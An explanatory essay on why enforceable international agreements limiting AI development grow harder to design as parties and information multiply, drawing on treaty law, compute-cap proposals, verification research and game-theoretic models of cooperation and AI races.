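# Why enforceable international agreements on AI get harder to design as actors and information multiply

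## What an enforceable agreement on AI requires

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment among governments to limit or supervise how people build and use AI systems. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that slower development would be better for the world, but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which both sides slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites this remark and examines why coordination is so hard. Governments have signed statements of principle about AI, but the leading AI powers have not yet signed anything backed by inspections or penalties.

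Amodei's reason, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, was that geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, Amodei said, the remaining contest would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which he was confident the two companies could work out. On this view, the trouble lies mostly between governments. The wish to slow down has since spread. By September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who agreed that development needs to slow. The current term is pacing, which means deliberately holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match.

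Shakeel Hashim's Transformer article *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. The executives' statements differ a little from this. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was willing to back a pause if every company and country joined, which suggests he would stop if he were sure the others would too. Such a party mainly needs assurance, and good evidence about its rivals might be enough, whereas one that gains by racing either way also needs the threat of a penalty.

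### From a rule to a penalty

An enforceable agreement needs a rule precise enough to make violations clear, evidence of whether each party is complying, a way to judge that evidence, and a penalty for violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides these functions among the rules, an institution that settles disputes and punishes violations, and technical checks such as chip tracking and on-site inspection.

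A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague for inspectors to check, so many proposals limit compute instead. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and at scale it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the total compute used in a training run is a key determinant of what a large model can do.

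*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft treaty, would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require monitoring from $10^{22}$. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week, and about 1,600 could reach the ban threshold in the same time. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ban threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten give a range of $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ for strict caps, a thousandfold spread, so negotiators could agree to set a precise limit and still disagree widely about what it should be.

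An enforceable agreement also needs evidence of compliance. Monitoring is the routine collection of data, such as chip locations or power use. Verification is broader and means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps the rule. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how well states can tell whether others comply. This is because a state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on ends up at a strategic disadvantage, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains. Domestic rules offer little help with verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme, and finds that none includes an independent technical check on the compute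 that developers report.

Someone then has to decide what the evidence means. High power use at a data centre could come from a forbidden training run or from millions of customers using a chatbot. An inspector who guesses wrong either misses a violation or raises a false alarm. The reputation of whoever decides also matters. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, observed that many of the United States' allies distrusted its evidence of arms-control violations, and added that some of them must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to punish anyone.

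Enforcement, in the strict sense, is the cost that other parties impose on a violator, together with their means of imposing it. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, made the basic point for nuclear weapons: the risk of detection does not deter a cheat who expects to come out ahead anyway. A small inequality captures it. Let $p$ be the chance of detection, $G$ the gain from cheating undetected, and $L$ the net loss that follows detection. Cheating is a bad bet only if

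$$pL > (1-p)G.$$

If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, the loss has to exceed a ninth of the gain, and if it is 50 per cent, the loss has to exceed the whole gain. If the injured parties only restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, $L$ is zero. No chance of detection short of certainty then deters anyone, because the cheat gains if undetected and breaks even if caught. This is why Iklé thought punishment had to go beyond restoration. $L$ is also the loss the cheat expects, so it shrinks with every doubt about whether the others will act.

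### Binding, without a world authority

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they must carry it out in good faith. A political statement, such as a summit declaration, creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores one may damage its reputation but does not break the law.

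A binding agreement between countries is weaker than a binding law within one, because no world government can enforce it. The closest equivalent is the UN Security Council, which Roberts describes as the court of last resort for the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the United States and China are permanent members with a veto, so the Council could hardly compel either one.

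The Vienna Convention mainly offers an injured state release from its own promise. If one side of a two-party treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties, a collective response requires the unanimous agreement of everyone except the violator. A single state can act alone if the breach specially affects it, or if the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties. A breach of a cap on AI training would probably meet that last condition. But suspending the cap would allow other states to respond to a forbidden training run with more training runs, which is the outcome the parties wanted to avoid. The Convention allows negotiators to write a better remedy into the treaty itself.

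The default procedure is also slow. A state that invokes a breach normally has to give three months' notice. If another party objects, the parties have twelve months to find a solution before either can ask for formal conciliation. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of their training compute at about six months. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training runs would quadruple during the twelve months allowed for finding a solution.

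An agreement between great powers therefore has to be largely self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to join and keep it without a higher authority compelling it to. This requires credible commitments, which are promises that others believe because keeping them will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a compute cap among the NATO countries and China, and assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. The main reason to comply is then reputation. States also keep non-binding political statements to protect their reputation, so in this scenario the legal form adds less than one might hope.

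### Two states, then twelve

Suppose two states agree that nobody on their territory may train a model with more than a stated amount of compute. At first, only a handful of companies can make a run that large, and all of them are based in one state or the other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar frontier at the time, with only a few companies capable of such runs and only once or twice a year. Each government has one rival to watch and a few firms to supervise.

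Then chips become cheaper and more plentiful, and ten more states and fifty companies become able to make such training runs. The cap does not bind the ten new states, because a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If all ten join, the number of pairs of states with a reason to watch each other rises from one to sixty-six. A joint inspectorate would spare them most of that monitoring, provided all twelve trusted it. Better training methods add a further difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall over time, in which case the parties must lower the cap, and each reduction brings more actors within reach of a violation.

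The actors in an AI agreement include the governments that sign the treaty and the developers that train AI models, either in their own data centres or in ones they rent from cloud providers. They also include the companies that supply the chips, where enforcement is much easier because there are so few of them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. Fifty developers may therefore all depend on the same five suppliers, and a government that can control those suppliers has less reason to worry about how many developers there are.

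The remaining actors are the people who publish and use open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them. A cap on new training does not affect a model that has already been copied to thousands of hard drives. The draft treaty partly addresses this by separately limiting further training of old models to $10^{23}$ FLOP, but enforcing that limit would still require someone to detect the training.

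Companies, research groups, criminal groups and individuals are non-state actors when they act in their own name rather than a government's. A treaty between states applies to them only through those states. Each government has to turn the cap into domestic law and set up any licences and inspections this requires. Under the Vienna Convention, it cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to comply. Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, for one's own gain. In the example, it could start with a government that orders a secret run or a company that deceives its own government, and the two might look identical from abroad. This is presumably why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists both domestic and foreign actors among those whose compliance governments should be able to verify.

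### What the parties know, and what anyone can predict

"Information" refers to at least three things in this debate, and more of one may make an agreement easier to design while more of another makes it harder.

Three kinds of knowledge affect an agreement on AI. The first is knowledge of rivals' capabilities, meaning how good their models are and how soon the next one will arrive. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a state that believes it has such a lead will look at a cap differently from one that believes it is level. The second, knowledge of rivals' compliance, is narrower and concerns whether they made a forbidden training run. A government can know everything about a rival's public models and nothing about an undeclared data centre. The third is knowledge of how dangerous the technology is, which affects whether a government wants a limit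 at all. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms has separate terms for each firm's technology, the delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and the risk of disaster.

Inspections that can expose cheating may also expose secrets a rival can use, which scholars of arms control call the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who visits a data centre to check compliance, for example, may learn how a rival trains its models and perhaps where its security is weak. Governments' beliefs about danger affect how much of this exposure they will accept. Finke argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections, which might otherwise have seemed too expensive or intrusive, because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. But governments that agree AI is dangerous may disagree about why. One may fear losing control of AI systems, another a rival's military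 AI, and another mass unemployment. They could all sign the same cap and then disagree over when to lift it.

"Predictable" is also ambiguous. It can refer to whether the parties will comply or to whether compliance will have the effect they intended. Finke notes that a limit on training compute will not by itself pause AI progress, because training data and algorithms keep improving. All twelve states could comply with the cap while a developer somewhere stays below it and still builds the system they were worried about. Conversely, a secret run above the cap might produce nothing dangerous.

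Some manoeuvres blur the line between whether developers comply with the cap and whether the cap has its intended effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), fine-tuning an existing model, and splitting a run across reporting boundaries. Depending on how negotiators word the rule, a developer who does one of these things may be breaking it, or may be complying while still producing a model that the cap was supposed to prevent. More actors make compliance harder to forecast, because there are more governments and firms whose behaviour has to be predicted. It is less clear that they make the effect of the cap much harder to predict, since the course of AI research was already uncertain with two actors.

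### What each kind of evidence can test

A researcher can use a formal model to add one party or one piece of information, hold everything else fixed, and work out whether cooperation is still in the parties' interest. The answer depends on assumed payoffs, which nobody has measured for advanced AI. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as the theory predicts, usually with small sums of money at stake. Simulation exercises are less controlled than experiments but better at revealing moves their designers hadn't considered. Forecasts show what informed people expect, but only later events can show whether those expectations were right.

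Past treaties provide evidence, unavailable from laboratory experiments, of how governments behave when their own security is at stake. This evidence is skewed because governments choose which treaties to sign, and it may not carry over to AI because warships are much easier to count than training runs. Engineering studies can establish whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre or recognise a forbidden training run, but not whether any government would act on the finding. Existing AI rules and talks, including those between the United States and China, indicate what governments and companies will accept today. Until a leading power has accepted inspections or penalties, they cannot show whether it would keep a burdensome commitment under pressure.

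## Formal models: what happens when parties are added

Game theorists study agreements that no higher authority enforces by asking whether any party would gain from breaking them. The parties' choices form an equilibrium if no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is often not an equilibrium when parties interact only once. It can become one when they interact repeatedly, because a party that cheats today may lose something later. Whether additional parties make restraint harder to sustain depends largely on what each party gains from the others' restraint.

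### Two ways to add a party

Suppose $n$ parties decide in every period whether to hold back on AI development. A party that holds back loses $c$ and gives a benefit $b$ to every party, including itself. Because $b$ is smaller than $c$, nobody would hold back if there were only one period. But $nb$ is larger than $c$, so everyone is better off if all hold back than if none do. The parties agree to hold back in every period, and if anyone fails to, they all stop holding back for good.

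A party that keeps the rule gets $nb-c$ in every period. A party that breaks it gets $(n-1)b$ once, while the others are still holding back, and nothing afterwards. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period against this one. Keeping the rule is worth $(nb-c)/(1-\delta)$ in total, which is at least $(n-1)b$ when

$$\delta \ge \frac{c-b}{(n-1)b}.$$

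The right-hand side falls as $n$ grows, so in this version a larger agreement is easier to keep. A party that cheats saves $c-b$ regardless of how many others have joined, but it would lose more with each party added.

Now suppose instead that one party's restraint produces a fixed total benefit $B$, which the $n$ parties share equally. Each gets $B/n$, and the condition becomes

$$\delta \ge \frac{nc-B}{(n-1)B}.$$

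The table compares the two versions for $c=1$. Both start from the same two-party agreement. The last column shows the second version when the other parties notice a violation only after two periods, which replaces the threshold with its square root.

| Parties | Fixed benefit to each party ($b=0.75$) | Fixed total benefit ($B=1.5$) | Fixed total benefit, slow detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
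| 5 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With a fixed total, the patience threshold rises steeply between two and five parties, then levels off below $c/B$ (about 0.67). Slow detection raises the threshold by a similar amount. Two parties that need two periods to notice a violation must be about as patient as five that notice it immediately.

Either version could describe AI. If each new developer adds a danger of its own, its restraint benefits the others as much as any other developer's does, and the benefit per party stays fixed. If new developers mostly divide up the same frontier research, each one's restraint removes a smaller share of the danger, and assuming a fixed total benefit is more accurate.

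Both versions rely on the threat of ending cooperation for good after a violation. Carrying out that threat would hurt the innocent parties as much as the cheat, so they would be tempted to forgive the violation and start again. A party that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analysed a repeated game that allows only punishments the parties would not prefer to call off. In that game, an agreement among many countries improves little on having none.

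### Who signs

The repeated game also treats membership as given. Barrett's other model lets each government choose whether to sign, and it started a large literature on environmental treaties. The standard version works as follows.

Each of $N$ identical countries chooses an effort $q$. It gains $b$ for every unit of effort that any country makes and pays $\frac{c}{2}q^2$ for its own. An outsider considers only its own gain and chooses $q=b/c$. The $k$ signatories choose what is best for them jointly, so each counts the gain to all $k$ and chooses $q=kb/c$. In units of $b^2/c$, a signatory ends up with

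$$\tfrac{1}{2}k^2+N-k.$$

If it leaves, the remaining $k-1$ signatories reduce their efforts, and the leaver gets

$$(k-1)^2+N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A country does at least as well by staying as by leaving only if $k^2-4k+3\le 0$. This factors into $(k-1)(k-3)\le 0$, so at most three countries stay, and the third is indifferent between staying and leaving.

With ten countries and no treaty, each country's payoff is 9.5. If all ten join, each gets 50, but a country that then leaves gets 81.5 because it still benefits from the other nine's efforts. If only three join, each member gets 11.5 and each outsider gets 15.5. If a fourth country then joined, its payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14.

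The condition no longer contains $N$, so adding countries does not reduce the treaty's membership, but it does reduce the share of the possible gain that the treaty secures. If only three countries exist, a three-member treaty secures all of the possible gain over having no treaty. That share falls to 45 per cent with five countries, 12 per cent with ten and 3 per cent with twenty.

Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* extends the model to many periods and finds that patience does not raise the limit. At most three countries join however much they value the future, because a patient country also values the future benefits of staying out. The result differs from that of the repeated game because Harstad considers only strategies that ignore how countries behaved in the past, which excludes the threat to end cooperation after a violation. In the repeated game, that threat alone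 sustained cooperation.

Actual environmental agreements are much larger. By Harstad's count, they have 25 members on average, and more than three quarters have over five. Some may be large because they require little of their members. The model may also omit whatever holds them together, for which there are several possible explanations.

One is a penalty for staying out, such as a restriction on trade. In the ten-country example, keeping all ten in takes a penalty of at least 31.5 on each outsider. With five countries, it takes only 4. The required penalty therefore rises from about a third of what a member gets from the full treaty to nearly two thirds, assuming members lose nothing by imposing it. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer included trade restrictions against outsiders. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty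 has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warned that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility and legitimacy.

The model also leaves out side payments. Countries that gain a lot from a treaty can pay others to join, and in some versions of the model these payments make even a full coalition stable if the countries are very unequal. Inequality without payments seems to help less. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) divided countries into two types, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that the difference did not enlarge the stable coalition. The limit of three countries also depends on the shape of the cost and benefit curves. Other curves give a limit of two or four, and some allow much larger coalitions.

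In Harstad's model, a vaguer treaty can attract more members. The treaty limits emissions but leaves each government to decide how much to invest in clean technology. If a member drops out, the others sign a short agreement while they wait for it to come back. Short agreements discourage investment, since a country with plenty of clean technology can expect the others to demand more from it in the next round. Dropping out therefore does more harm to every country, including the one that leaves, and under some conditions all countries join. If the treaty's length is fixed in advance, membership is again limited to three countries.

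### When nobody can tell who cheated

In the repeated game above, every party eventually sees what every other party did. Under that assumption, the folk theorem of game theory shows that players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. The theorem still holds with noisy information in many settings, but it applies to a fixed number of players as their patience grows.

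Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, fixed the players' patience and asked what happens when the signals they see hardly depend on any one player's actions. They measured this dependence using differential privacy, a standard for protecting people whose records are in a database. A published statistic is private in this sense if changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any published result. Such a statistic therefore gives little evidence of whether any one player cheated.

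Let $\varepsilon+\gamma$ measure how far one player's action can shift the probabilities of the signals, and scale payoffs to run from 0 to 1. In any equilibrium, no player can then be giving up more in a single period than

$$\eta=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(\varepsilon+\gamma).$$

Only fear of punishment stops a player from taking a short-term gain, and the punishment depends on the signal. If cheating barely affects the signal, it barely changes the chance of punishment. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon+\gamma=0.01$, no player will give up a short-term gain above 0.09. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit rises to 0.99, so the result barely constrains very patient players.

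Each player's compliance becomes harder to detect as the number of players, $n$, grows. If everyone observes only the overall share of players who complied, with a constant amount of noise, the bound on $\eta$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}/n$. Going from ten players to a hundred cuts the bound by a factor of about seven.

This also matters for prediction. The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that it is nearly useless for forecasting. Pai and colleagues observe that a large noisy game may have only a few equilibria, and sometimes one, because players do roughly what they would do in a single round. Their result rules out some outcomes that are worse than single-round play. But where the single round is a prisoner's dilemma, the outcome is also worse than patient players could have achieved in a small group. For an AI agreement, this would mean that adding parties makes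 the outcome easier to predict, and that the likely outcome is that nobody complies.

Better monitoring can restore cooperation, and the theory gives an idea of how much is needed. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) shows that cooperation is impossible if monitoring produces much less information per player than the discount rate. An inspectorate with a fixed budget therefore gets weaker as members join, because its information is spread over more parties. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2021 version, random audits are enough if total information grows slightly faster than the number of players. The formula from Pai and colleagues gives a similar result. If inspectors visit a random 5 per cent of the parties each period, the limit at a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.45, whether there are a hundred parties or a thousand.

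In separate work, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that a large society almost certainly contains some "bad apples", members who will defect whatever the incentives. If each party has a 5 per cent chance of being one, the chance that an agreement includes at least one is 10 per cent with two parties, 46 per cent with twelve and 92 per cent with fifty. A fifty-party agreement that punished any defection by ending cooperation for everyone would therefore almost certainly collapse. The group needs punishments that leave defectors worse off than everyone else, and suspending an AI cap does this poorly.

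How much of this applies to AI depends on who the players are. If the United States ignored a cap, its training runs would noticeably change the average. The theorem applies much better to thousands of people fine-tuning open-weight models on rented chips, because an observer might at most notice that misuse had increased.

### Haggling over the terms

The models so far assume that the parties know what they are agreeing to. Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that the patience that helps enforcement can make it harder to reach agreement.

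In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible deals. Each prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. They hold out until one gives in, and both lose out while they wait. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, with the usual results. The states' discount rate $r$ (low for patient states) and the time it takes to detect a violation enter the condition for enforcing the deal only as a product, so halving the detection time helps as much as halving the discount rate. Lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to renege. A cap that froze the present American lead in AI might have this problem.

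In the bargaining phase, patience works the other way. A better deal pays off for as long as the agreement lasts, so a patient state puts a high value on winning the argument, and another year of waiting costs it little. Unless one side gives in at once, the expected delay is

$$T=\frac{x-y}{r\,[1+c_1+c_2-(x-y)]},$$

where $x-y$ is the difference between the two deals, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are what each state loses per year without one. With the values that Fearon uses as an illustration ($x-y=1$ and both costs equal to 5), a discount rate of 10 per cent a year gives an expected delay of one year. At 1 per cent it is ten years.

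The result depends on states having only two deals to choose from. If they can propose any compromise and know each other's interests, standard bargaining theory predicts immediate agreement however patient they are. If they are unsure of each other's interests, some equilibria have long delays and others do not. Fearon concedes that the theory gives no clear answer here, so the argument shows that patience can cause delay, but not that it usually does.

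Some Cold War evidence supports this. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles thought the arms race was costly but still preferred to wait for better terms. Once satellites could count missiles from space, the talks that led to the 1972 SALT I agreement stalled mainly over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

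Fearon's model has only two states, but if a treaty needs everyone's consent, each additional party can also hold out. In the world trade talks that Fearon describes, negotiators let deadlines pass while each waited for the others to concede. The key concessions in the Kennedy Round of the 1960s came just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out.

The model also implies that states reach a short agreement faster than a long one, because they have less to gain by holding out. A two-year cap on AI training should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, but each party would also have less to lose by breaking the two-year cap.

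There is also a selection effect, because states that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain hard over it. According to Fearon, they may talk about monitoring, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. If states agree easily on a vague declaration on AI, that is therefore weak evidence that a binding treaty would be easy to conclude.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

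Most of these models assume that parties are tempted to cheat. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) question whether this temptation exists for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Their model has two states and a single round, so neither state can punish the other later. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

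Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, the cost $C$ falls on both. The model puts the chance of this at 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused, so the safety level $s$ of a racing state is 0.85. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and it does so more when technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, is low. Let $P$ be a state's chance of winning if both pause. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

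$$C\ge\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1.$$

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with $\sigma=0.1$, each will pause if the other does, provided it thinks losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Below this threshold, both race. If the ratio is above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between these two values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and each state, like Hassabis, needs assurance about the other.

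The outcome is different when the lead is so large that the leader would win nine times in ten. For values of $C$ between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader then pauses and the laggard races, because racing is the laggard's only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. It is a problem for anyone who hopes that a dominant country could make the world safe by stopping first.

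The model makes a good case that racing need not be in a state's interest. It is less useful for judging whether racing is in any state's interest today, because nobody has measured $C$. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that governments take loss of control more seriously. But a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without believing that the catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The paper also acknowledges that self-interest may not be enough, since states might still be unable to verify a moratorium.

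They use two players on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. They leave an $n$-player version to future work, since more states may acquire the capacity later. They expect, based on an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, that extra players would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational.

Their own formula suggests the same. If $n$ equally capable states compete under the same rules, $P$ is $1/n$, and the threshold for keeping to a general pause rises from 1.6 with two states to 3.1 with five and 3.7 with ten, then levels off near 4.2. As in the repeated game with a fixed total benefit, the first few added states account for most of the added difficulty.

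*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race with many players, using development teams in place of states. Teams that skip safety precautions work faster but risk a disaster, and over time teams copy whoever is doing well. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, safe development is better for the group whenever the risk of disaster exceeds 33 per cent. However, safe behaviour prevails only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent with two teams, or 94 per cent with five. Between 33 per cent and these higher thresholds, everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, but the population drifts towards unsafe development. This range widens as teams are added because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that skips precautions, and that team wins. The teams imitate each other and do not reason about treaties,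 so the percentages are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Still, this quite different method leads to the same conclusion, that cooperation is harder with more parties.

### When a few actors hold most of the capability

What matters in these models is how many actors' choices affect the outcome, which may be far from the number of treaty signatories. If three actors hold nearly all frontier capability, the pessimistic membership result becomes rather encouraging, because an agreement would need only those three. A hundred other governments could stay out without much effect, which is part of the case for small-group agreements.

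Concentration helps with monitoring for the same reason, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the states with the smallest chance of winning need the greatest fear of catastrophe to deter them from racing. Their racing adds little danger while their chances are small, but cheaper chips and better training methods would make it more dangerous.

The membership model of climate agreements fits AI badly in one respect. It adds up every country's effort, so one country doing too little harms the others only slightly. In a race, an outsider's gains may make the signatories worse off, which gives them a reason to leave that the model omits. Repeated games have a related problem. They rely on retaliation in later rounds, but a party that expects a decisive lead from one violation may not expect any later rounds. Fearon makes this point about civil wars,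 where a faction that seizes power can weaken its opponents too much for them to retaliate.

If a single unrestrained developer could cause a catastrophe, adding up efforts is wrong in another way, because restraint is worth something only if everyone shows it. Suppose safety is worth 1.5 to each party, holding back means giving up a benefit of 1, and each party believes that every other party is 95 per cent likely to comply, independently of the rest. With two parties, holding back is clearly worthwhile. With eight, the chance that the other seven all comply is 70 per cent, so holding back is worth an expected 1.05, barely more than the benefit given up. With nine, it is worth slightly less than 1, so nobody holds back, even though every party would if it were sure the others would too. If each party were 99 per cent confident in every other, an agreement among forty parties would be worthwhile.

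## Formal models: what happens when parties know more

In formal models, the effect of more information on parties that distrust each other depends on whether the information concerns their rivals' capabilities, their rivals' compliance with an agreement, or the dangers of the technology. The best-known model of an AI race deals with information about capabilities. It contains no agreement, but it shows how such information affects rivals who have not reached one or whose agreement has collapsed.

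### A race that is safer in ignorance

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

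A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity between teams. At $e=0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skimping on safety adds at most one point to a team's score, so $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At $\mu=1$ a reckless team can make up the whole difference between the worst capability and the best, but at $\mu=10$ it rarely catches a skilled team.

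Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case the cut adds a risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance at $s=\mu/(en)$.

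If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it sets its safety at $x/K$, where $K=en-e+1$, or at 1 if $x$ exceeds $K$, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If every team knows every capability, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two matters. The leader sets its safety at $\Delta/e$ (at most 1), the highest level at which the second team would still rather lose than take the risks needed to win.

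The probability of disaster follows from these choices. Each case has two formulas, depending on whether $\mu$ is below the bound in the last column.

| What teams know | Risk if $\mu$ is below the bound | Risk otherwise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1-\frac{\mu}{en}$ | $0$ | $en$ |
| Their own capability | $1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)K}$ | $\frac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n}$ | $K$ |
| Everyone's capability | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n}$ | $e$ |

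With enmity at its maximum ($e=1$), they give the following risks.

| What teams know | $\mu=2$, two teams | $\mu=2$, five teams | $\mu=10$, two teams | $\mu=10$, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

At $\mu=2$, adding teams and giving teams more knowledge both make the race more dangerous. Adding teams increases the danger more, and with five teams, knowing each other's capabilities makes almost no difference.

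Armstrong and colleagues note two exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, more teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as more teams join. At full enmity, five teams are safer than two once $\mu$ passes about 7.3. At $e=0.5$ and $\mu=5$, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

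The other exception is that when enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it can be safer for each team to know every team's capability than to know only its own. With two teams, $e=0.5$ and $\mu=1$, the risk is 42 per cent if capabilities are public and 56 per cent if they are private.

In the model, complete ignorance is always the safest case. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It is a poor description of companies that constantly test their models and publish the scores. The more relevant comparison now is between knowing only one's own capability and knowing everyone's, and neither is safer in every case.

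### Close rivals and distant ones

In that model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If $k_i$ is state $i$'s capability minus its safety, its chance of beating state $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}.$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The parameter $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A party with a half-point lead wins 62 per cent of the time at $m=1$ and 95 per cent of the time at $m=6$.

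In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard gains little by cutting corners and the leader has room to be careful. If they discover they are close, they drastically reduce safety in order to win. In the plotted example with high enmity, the first effect is stronger up to a decisiveness of about 6, beyond which public information is riskier than private. The added risk is not necessarily large. When luck plays no part, the model reduces to the one by Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of 49 per cent at the same settings whether information is public or private.

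Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War races. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the United States would give up. But the Soviet Union gave no evidence for the claim, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000.

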